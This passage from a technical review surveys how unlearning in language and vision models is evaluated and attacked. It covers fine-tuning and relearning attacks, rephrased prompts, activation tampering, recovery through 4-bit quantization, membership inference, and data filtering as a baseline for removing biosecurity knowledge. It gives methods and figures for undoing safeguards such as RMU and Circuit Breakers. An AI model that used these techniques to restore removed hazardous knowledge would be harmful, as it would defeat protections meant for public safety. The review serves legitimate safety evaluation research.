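where aᵢ is the probability of token i among desired answers and bᵢ its probability among undesired ones. Suppose P = 0.9 and each kind of answer always uses one fixed token. Both sums are 1, and the rebound is −0.8, a strong pull away from the desired answer. If the desired answers are instead spread evenly over ten tokens, the first sum is 0.1 and the rebound is about 0.01. A narrow habit is therefore easier to reverse.

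If we take "desired" to mean an answer that doesn't reveal the forgotten fact, the theory predicts that a fixed refusal will be fragile. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse recovered faster on same-form questions than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. The full equation also scales the forces by how similarly training and test examples affect the model's parameters. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that same-form questions produce gradients closer to those of the forgotten questions.

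Huang and colleagues tested the theory on safety training, harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning, and sentiment, so applying it to unlearning is an extrapolation. Their first-order equations describe small steps and assume that the pattern of influence between examples stays roughly stable. Earlier work supports that assumption for limited runs that update all the weights. By contrast, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned until accuracy levelled off, and Yoon and colleagues mostly trained small added matrices rather than all the weights.

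### JensUn

Singh and colleagues propose JensUn, which also trains a model to refuse but lasted much longer. On the forget set, it pushes the model's predictions towards the words "No idea". On the retain set, it keeps them close to the original model's. Both parts use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q)/2

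JensUn's divergence is bounded, and its gradient is small when the refusal is very unlikely. If the model gives the next refusal token a probability q, the total size of the gradient is 2(1 − q) with the ordinary KL loss and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) with JensUn's. For q = 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. JensUn therefore changes the model little at first, while the KL loss makes large changes before the retain-set term has any effect. Singh and colleagues were able to run JensUn for longer without ruining the model.

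The table shows accuracy on the 100 forgotten questions, which was 76% in the original model.

| Method | Unlearning steps | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated data | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| RMU | 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| RMU | 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |

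JensUn's best result, 3% after both kinds of fine-tuning, needs 400 unlearning steps. At the default 200, retain-set fine-tuning recovered about as much as it did with RMU. Huang and colleagues' equation suggests why longer unlearning might help. As P approaches 1, the factor P(1 − P) approaches zero, so a small step barely changes even a narrow refusal.

In the same experiment, syntactic diversification alone did not prevent recovery. Singh and colleagues' default unlearning set contained five paraphrases of every question, yet the model unlearned with gradient difference still recovered to about 50% after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

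In tests resembling Deeb and Roger's, they then trained JensUn models on some of the forgotten material. After relearning two of the five topics for 200 steps, a model answered 5% of the questions on the other three, and after 1,000 steps it answered 15%. In another test, a model unlearned only the 20 questions about the Salem witch trials. Relearning 2, 5 or 10 of them brought back at most one of the held-out answers.

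If fine-tuning doesn't recover the facts, JensUn may have either removed them or made the model's refusal hard to undo. No model retrained without these historical topics exists for comparison, but one would probably guess at an unfamiliar date instead of always refusing.

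## Attacks through prompts, activations and compression

Customers who can use a model only through a chat window can't fine-tune it, but they can reword their questions. Other tests, such as changing the model's activations while it runs or rounding its weights to save memory, require access to the weights but little or no training. These tests teach the model little or nothing about the forgotten material, so a recovered answer is easier to trace to the weights than one that appears after fine-tuning.

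### Rephrased questions and hints

The simplest test only requires asking the model questions. If rewording a question recovers the answer, the unlearning had suppressed the response to one wording. If no wording the tester tries works, the knowledge may be gone, or the tester may have missed the right prompt, since there are far too many to try them all.

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, to make it forget three celebrities but keep recognising seven others. They then asked the model to name the person in a photograph, asked again in other words, and asked whether the photograph showed a particular person. They also repeated the first question after a vague hint, such as a remark about a veteran football coach for a photograph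 of Alex Ferguson. The table shows how often the model recognised the person.

| Method | Forgotten, named | Forgotten, reworded | Forgotten, yes/no | Forgotten, with hint | Retained, named | Retained, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 81.1% | 95.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.3% | 0.3% | 84.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 46.0% | 2.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 40.6% | 79.9% |
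| SLUG | 4.3% | 25.3% | 88.7% | 32.7% | 21.3% | 57.9% |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 7.0% | 93.0% | 15.0% | 40.3% | 65.6% |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 96.7% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

Several models that almost never named a forgotten person still answered yes when given the name. Lin and colleagues infer that the visual association may have survived. But the score counts every yes as recognition, so a model that always answered yes would appear to recognise everyone. Pairing photographs with wrong names would help distinguish recognition from a tendency to answer yes.

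The hints are also weaker evidence than they look. With RMU, a hint raised recognition of the forgotten people by 33 points and of the retained people by 39, so it seems to have helped a damaged model name people in general. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retained celebrities gained because some shared a profession or public role with the forgotten ones. There is also no retrained model for comparison, which would show how often a model can guess a name from the hint and a photograph of an unfamiliar face.

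HFRU, which changes only the part of the model that processes images, did well on all four tests. It also raised recognition of the retained celebrities far above the original model's level, so it did more than make the model forget three people. With most unlearning methods, fine-tuning on photographs of the forgotten people restored the model's knowledge of them.

### Predicting the worst prompt from attacks on activations and weights

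An attacker with the weights can change the activations directly, by altering either the numbers that represent the prompt's words or the activations in later layers. If a small change restores the answers, the unchanged weights could still produce them. A failed attack doesn't rule this out, because a different layer or a larger change might have worked.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether developers can also use such attacks to anticipate prompts that nobody has found yet. They applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, and saved eight versions from each run. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They then ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which changed activations, removed weights or briefly fine-tuned the model.

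Each attack had to work for any question, and a single added string or change to the activations can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. It can still make a model better at taking the test, though. The best prompt attack raised even the original model's accuracy from 70% to 75%, so a gain of a few points in an unlearned model isn't necessarily recovered knowledge.

The table shows the accuracy on the biology questions and the general conversation score, out of 10, for the best version from some of the methods. Representation rerouting is the technique behind Circuit Breakers, and ELM stands for Erasure of Language Memory.

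| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A failed prompt attack is weak evidence that unlearning worked. With representation rerouting, five kinds of prompt attack raised accuracy by at most two points, but tampering with the model restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps in every model that had kept its general abilities, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, but its model could barely hold a conversation.

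The results of tampering attacks also helped predict how a model would do under the worst prompt attack. Models that were vulnerable to changed activations, removed weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text tended to be more vulnerable to prompts as well. Che and colleagues tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they included tampering attacks, so the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%.

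Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious upper estimate of how well prompt attacks could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried private prompt attacks that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65.

These patterns are not guaranteed to hold for other models. All 65 models come from one base model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. Fine-tuning tests may also overstate the risk for a model whose weights stay private, because fine-tuning can restore abilities that no prompt could reach. When the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the tests measure a risk it actually faces.

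### Recovery through quantization

Quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, requires access to the weights. However, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that it requires neither special prompts nor training on the forget set. Someone who only wants to run the model on a cheaper computer could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) discovered the effect using the MUSE benchmark in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The table shows word-for-word recall of the forget set at full precision and with 4-bit weights. The last three methods add a term to gradient ascent or NPO that either trains the model on the retain set as usual or penalizes changes to its predictions on that set.

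| Model | News, full | News, 4-bit | Books, full | Books, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 16.6 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Rounding the weights can't add the text of Harry Potter to a model, and it slightly lowered the retrained model's recall, so the recovered passages must have come from the unlearned model's weights. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed recall.

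Zhang and colleagues summarise the damage as a rise from 21% to 83% in the share of forgotten knowledge that the models retained. The second figure needs some care because, in the case they describe (gradient ascent with a penalty, applied to the books), they divide by the compressed original's recall, 75.6/85.3, to get 89%. By the same measure, the retrained model retains 16% of the books but 54% of the news articles, even though it never read those articles, so the books are much clearer evidence.

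They explain the effect by the size of the rounding step. With N bits, the step is

Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where max|w| is the largest weight in a group. If that weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves another weight from 0.21 to 0.23. At 4 bits both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 0.2125 and 0.23125. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar account.

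But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model has billions of weights. If unlearning moves many of them by 0.01 and the rounding step is 0.1, about one in ten will cross a rounding boundary and move by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.01. Small changes spread over many weights should therefore often survive rounding.

### A rounding fault in the unlearning code

In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) trace much of the recovery to a rounding error during unlearning. Many unlearning programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, but a typical unlearning step changes a weight by only about 0.00001, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value at every step. In their tests, this froze 83–95% of the weights.

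Nearly all the weights that changed were smaller than about 0.004, where bfloat16 numbers are closer together. Some 4-bit formats have a wide gap around zero and round most of these weights to zero or nearly zero, both before and after unlearning. Compressing the model to one of these formats would therefore erase most of the changes.

Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so a step of 0.00001 moves the weight about one time in six. They unlearned the MUSE news articles with NPO and retain-set training, stopping before the models had forgotten too much. These are the average recall scores over three seeds.

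| Model | Before compression | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Unlearned, ordinary rounding | 9.1 | 34.0 |
| Unlearned, stochastic rounding | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Unlearned, 32-bit weights | 12.7 | 14.8 |

So changing how the program stores weights removed most of the recovery, even with the same unlearning loss. Differences in weight storage may also explain some disagreements between papers. Five of the seven public codebases that Yuan and Yuan checked use ordinary bfloat16 rounding by default on a single GPU. One popular toolkit switches to 32-bit weights when it runs on several GPUs, so two labs could get different results from the same code.

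The remedy lets the weights move, so the old learning rate may then be too high. With gradient difference on Qwen2.5-1.5B, stochastic rounding lowered the average probability of retained answers from 86% to 26%. Very coarse rounding during compression also still allows some recovery. Recovery depends on the compression format too. Two common formats that scale weights in small groups restored little text in these tests. Zhang and colleagues had found that the same two algorithms restored about as much as simple rounding, but they did not state the group size.

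A model can also pass the test because it unlearned almost nothing. In part of Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary rounding froze 90% of the weights that Yuan and Yuan tried to train. The probability of the answers it was meant to forget was 59.9% in the original model, 58.4% after unlearning and 58.5% after compression.

### Other remedies for quantization

The other remedies mostly make the weight changes larger. Zhang and colleagues raise the learning rate but update only the parts of the model with the largest forgetting gradients. They report that the results depend heavily on the settings.

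Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, train small added matrices at a higher learning rate and merge them into the weights before compression. On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent with a penalty gave recall of 0.00 before compression and 0.14 after. But their models unlearned without these matrices don't show the failure the method is meant to fix. With NPO and retain-set training, recall of the books was still 54.6 before compression, so the model had not forgotten much, and it fell to 41.2 after. On the news articles, recall after compression was 37.8 with the added matrices and 23.9 with ordinary unlearning.

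A model unlearned with MASC, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, had a recall of 1.1 on the news articles, and this rose to 5.8 when the model was compressed to 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026), whose method changes internal representations, reports no consistent recovery of unlearned content at 4 or 8 bits.

If unlearning survives compression, the weight changes were large enough or suitably placed, but the information may still be in the model. In image classifiers, rounding the weights did not restore knowledge of forgotten photographs, although fine-tuning on the retain set easily did.

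### What a membership inference score measures

In a membership inference attack, the attacker looks for signs that an example was once in the training data instead of trying to recover an answer. The attacker needs the example and the model's output probabilities for it.

Suppose an attacker tests 100 forgotten photographs and 100 unseen ones, and labels 60 of the forgotten and 40 of the unseen as training data. The true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 40%. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these rates, 20 percentage points. The accuracy is 60%, because the attacker is right about 60 photographs in each group.

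That difference could come from a leak, or from the forgotten photographs being more typical of their class. The same attack on a retrained model might label 55 of the first group and 40 of the second as training data, an advantage of 15 points even though the retrained model saw neither group.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, remove this bias by averaging over every way of dividing the data, so that each example is as likely to be forgotten as unseen. They prove that a retrained model then gives any attacker an advantage of exactly zero. As a cheaper approximation, their SWAP test exchanges the two groups and repeats the experiment. In the example:

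| | First run | Groups exchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 55% − 40% = 15 points | 40% − 55% = −15 points | 0 points |
| Unlearned model | 60% − 40% = 20 points | 45% − 55% = −10 points | 5 points |

The real leak is 5 points. Tu and colleagues define unlearning quality as 1 minus the advantage of the best possible attacker, and show that a certificate of the kind discussed earlier limits that advantage. Nobody can try every attacker, so in practice the score is only as reliable as the strongest attack somebody has run.

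### Attacks tailored to each example

Many papers use one attack for all examples, such as a single cutoff on the model's confidence. For example, retrained models might give the correct label a probability of 97% for a typical airplane photograph and 30% for an odd one, while the unlearned model gives 99% and 60%. With a cutoff of 80%, the attack would guess that the typical photograph was in the training data and the odd one was not, for both kinds of model. It would find no difference between them, although the unlearned model is twice as confident as the retrained models about the odd photograph.

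Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, build a separate attack for each example:

1. Train many models with the example and then unlearn it.
2. Train many others without the example.
3. Record the probability p that each model gives to the correct label, as log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a bell curve to each group.
4. See which curve better explains the value from the model under attack.

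Suppose the curves for one photograph are centred on 2 for unlearned models and 0 for retrained ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a model that gives 1.5 (a probability of about 82%) is unlearned is then 0.88/(0.88 + 0.32), or about 73%.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and applied each unlearning method to 40 forget sets per model. This gave the attacker 128 models of each kind for every photograph in the class they studied. Against SCRUB and L1-sparse unlearning, the best general attack was right less than 55% of the time. The tailored attack's margin over guessing was two to three times as large. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the general attack, which needs less compute, may still be useful for comparing methods.

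Averages also hid harm to individual examples. Every method made some forgotten photographs easier to identify than before. One version of gradient difference also made nearly 70% of the retained photographs in the class easier to identify, probably because it trains on them again.

They repeated the test on PaLM 2, a language model, after fine-tuning it on invented private facts, false answers and random strings. The tailored attack stayed above 80% accuracy on the facts and false answers, however long unlearning ran. The random strings were hardest to identify after two passes of training on the retain set. By the tenth pass, they were as easy to identify as before unlearning, because the model now gave them unusually low probability.

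Stopping separately for each string didn't solve this. Hayes and colleagues stopped gradient ascent on each string once its probability had fallen to the retrained average, but the probability often kept falling as the model unlearned the others. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

The attack assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure, has similar data and can train hundreds of models, so it is a better measure of the worst case than of a likely attack. Its success shows that unlearned and retrained models differ on that example, but not that anyone could reconstruct the example. Its failure could come from using too few models or from a poor fit to the bell curves. Chance also affects the result. For one photograph that the attack usually identified, it misclassified 10 of 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training data.

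### Traces left by unlearning

A single attack score can conflate whether a model still contains information from an example with whether an outsider can tell that the model was once trained on it. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) separates these two questions.

MUSE's privacy score makes the difference visible. Take one forgotten and one unseen passage, and let A be how often the forgotten one looks less familiar to the model. The score is

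100 × (A − A_retrained) / A_retrained

In Yuan and Yuan's experiments, A was 0.477 for the retrained model, which is close to chance. It was almost 0 for the original model, giving a score near −100, and almost 1 after ten passes of unlearning with stochastic rounding, giving a score of 109.6. An attacker could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly in both the original and unlearned models, because the original predicted them too well and the unlearned model predicted them too poorly.

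Refusals can leave a similar trace. If a model answers ordinary questions about a person but oddly refuses to discuss one subject, the refusal suggests that somebody removed something. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that such refusals can let outsiders who see only a model's text answers work out which questions it was made to forget. This may do little harm for a dangerous subject, since the developer may have announced the removal. But for a patient's diagnosis or a confidential merger, the fact that a question was worth suppressing may be the secret. A retrained model would show no such trace, because it would treat the missing fact like any other fact it had never learned.

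## Language models trained without the unwanted data

Developers rarely retrain a large language model just to compare it with an unlearned one. The nearest substitute is a model trained from the start on data with the unwanted material filtered out. The small models trained without Korean or without multiplication were clean controls because the researchers knew exactly which text to leave out, whereas researchers filtering out hazardous biology first have to find the relevant text.

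### How filtering works and what it misses

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out the knowledge that WMDP's biosecurity questions test, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A keyword search flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had extracted these terms from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set.
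2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document: 8.4% of the documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of the documents there. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computation.

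In a test on labelled documents, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. At those rates, a search that caught 980 of 1,000 relevant documents would also discard about 1,250 irrelevant ones. The rates may not hold for ordinary web pages, because much of the test set was biology papers and a language model had labelled its web pages.

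Unwanted text can also appear in a document that is mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. They therefore filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They use either loss masking, where the model reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, or removal, where a placeholder replaces the tokens.

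A model trained on perfectly filtered data would still know ordinary biology. It could work out some of the missing facts, and it would already have the vocabulary and concepts to learn the rest quickly.

### What a filtered model scores

WMDP has no retrained model, so the filtered models give a rough idea of what an unlearned model should score on it. The "harder questions" in the table exclude 405 questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. In the last biosecurity test, the model rates each answer without seeing the other options. Random guessing would score 25% on every test.

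| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Biosecurity, harder questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Biosecurity, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score about 15 points above chance on the full multiple-choice test. Some of that margin comes from guessable questions, and some may come from documents that the filter missed. But the result suggests that an unlearned model scoring 26% is well below the score it would get if the papers had been left out of its training data. Applying Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model also produced slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, but its effects were much easier to undo.

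### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for two passes over all 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones protected by Circuit Breakers, alone or combined with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an attacker alters its activations.

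They report that the filtered models resisted the attack for its full length, which was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other defences could withstand. The forget set includes papers used to write the test questions, so this attack could teach a model the answers even if it did not know them before.

The reported runs all used the same learning rate, though, and experiments on unlearned models have shown that this choice matters a lot. The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect getting the data to be harder, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

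Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikitext did not change the filtered models' biosecurity scores, but it quickly undid the Circuit Breakers safeguard in other models. Wikitext evidently did not teach the filtered models the answers, so the knowledge that the Circuit Breakers models recovered must already have been in their weights.

### Activation attacks on multiple-choice questions

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by changing their activations. They searched for a change that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change while it answered the test questions. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprisingly large amount, but it failed when the models had to rate each answer separately.

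O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, part of the gain that activation attacks produce in unlearned models may not come from surviving knowledge, because a model that never had the knowledge improves too.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers with false information and added the results to the filtered training data, hoping to make the models more resistant. The false papers often raised the models' biosecurity scores instead. O'Brien and colleagues think the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

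### Information supplied in the prompt

Models trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had a language model write a question about each. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit Breakers made models worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

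A retrained model should be able to answer a question when it is given the answer, so an unlearned model that can't do so differs from a retrained one. Keeping this ability is therefore not a failure of deletion, but it does leave a gap for developers worried about misuse, since many models can now search the web.

### Selective gradient masking

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make training more tolerant of missed documents. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a few weights in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and deletes them after training. How it treats a piece of text depends on the label:

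- **Unwanted.** The whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- **Safe.** The reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled.** Training changes all the weights as usual.

Missed documents end up in the third group. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject updates those weights the most, even though nothing forces it to. In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved weights, their model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

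Their main experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filter) and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filter). They also applied RMU to a model trained on all the articles.

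They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology fell to that of the model trained on everything.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Tokens relative to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 1.00 |

SGTM's final model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the two filtered models, performing about as well as a model trained normally with about 5% less computation. Ataee and Triantafillou found with collapsed models that general damage can look like resistance. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues took earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, saved when their general-knowledge loss was the same as SGTM's, and attacked them in the same way.

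The SGTM model took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered checkpoint did, so its slightly weaker general ability doesn't explain its resistance to relearning. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that the method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

### Relearning cost as a ratio

The last column of that table is a convenient way to state robustness. Let T be the number of forget-set tokens that a model needs before it performs as well on the unwanted subject as the original model. The relearning-cost ratio is

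R = T(unlearned model) / T(filtered model)

For RMU, R = 13/92 ≈ 0.14. A model that had never trained on the biology articles needed about seven times as much text to reach the same point, so most of RMU's rapid recovery can't be new learning. This figure comes from one unlearning method with one group of settings, so it is weak evidence about other methods. The strongest version of UNDO, which relearned about as slowly as a retrained model in small-scale tests, would have an R near 1.

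A ratio above 1 means the model is harder to teach than one that never saw the material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) aim for this in *DETER*. They train on text with medical documents filtered out, but after every 50 training steps they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text from PubMed, a collection of research papers, each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. The last three columns are ratios to filtering alone.

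| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 1.34 | 1.26 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.43 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.40 | 1.50 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 1.47 | 2.16 | 20.36 |

RMU's ratios are above 1 here because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on filtered data, so these ratios can't be compared with the 0.14 from Wikipedia.

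An attack can have a high ratio and still need few tokens. In the largest model, DETER's ratio of 20 corresponds to only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report the number of tokens.

### What the ratio depends on

If a filter misses some of the unwanted data, the model trained on what remains relearns quickly, and any unlearned model looks better by comparison. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many medical tokens to relearn as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the token-removal model 13 times as many. The ratio of RMU's tokens to the filtered model's is therefore 0.67, 0.33 or 0.08, depending on which filtered model is used for comparison. Rathi and Radford also flipped some of the filter's labels at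 random. When the labels were good to begin with, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up after about 100,000 tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' needed at least 85 million. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but tested them on research papers. A little fine-tuning on PubMed can teach a model how such papers are written, which lowers its loss even if it learns hardly any medicine. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both training and testing, so their models couldn't lower their loss by learning a new style.

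Some text is far more useful to an attacker than the rest. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on a software library for tracing what a model learned from which data, fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, mostly from WMDP's forget set. Leaving out the most influential 10% of the tokens raised the model's loss on the biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. Two attacks with the same number of tokens can therefore differ greatly in strength, so a ratio comparing two models is meaningful only if both are attacked with the same data.

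Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to recover from either filtering or RMU. The share fell faster for RMU, so filtering's advantage grew with model size. They warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights. Their models and Glarou and Jaggi's are all smaller than the 6.9-billion-weight models in *Deep Ignorance*, so these 2026 results add to the evidence but don't extend it to larger models.

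### Slow relearning without missing knowledge

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that slow relearning reflects missing information. Its simplest counterexample, which works like the earlier two-weight network, is a model whose only weight is zero. This model always outputs zero and gives no information about the task, but a single training step can make it perform the task perfectly.

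They then returned to the *Deep Ignorance* models. Some weights in a transformer can be rescaled in pairs so that the changes cancel out and the model's outputs stay the same. This leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, but gradient descent may then train it faster or more slowly. They fine-tuned four versions for 293 steps on biosecurity questions and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
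|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strongly filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strongly filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The table doesn't fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account. The rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model on the training questions, but any model can memorise those answers because the attack supplied them. On the held-out questions it was still six points behind, although the results varied by several points between runs. The attack was also far shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

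The model in the second row poses the more serious problem for relearning tests. It had trained on all the hazardous papers and forgotten nothing, yet after the attack it scored slightly lower on held-out questions than the filtered model. A relearning-cost ratio near 1 could arise in the same way. The comparison is more reliable if the attacker may rescale both models and choose the best learning rate for each, so that the ratio compares the most efficient attacks on the two models.
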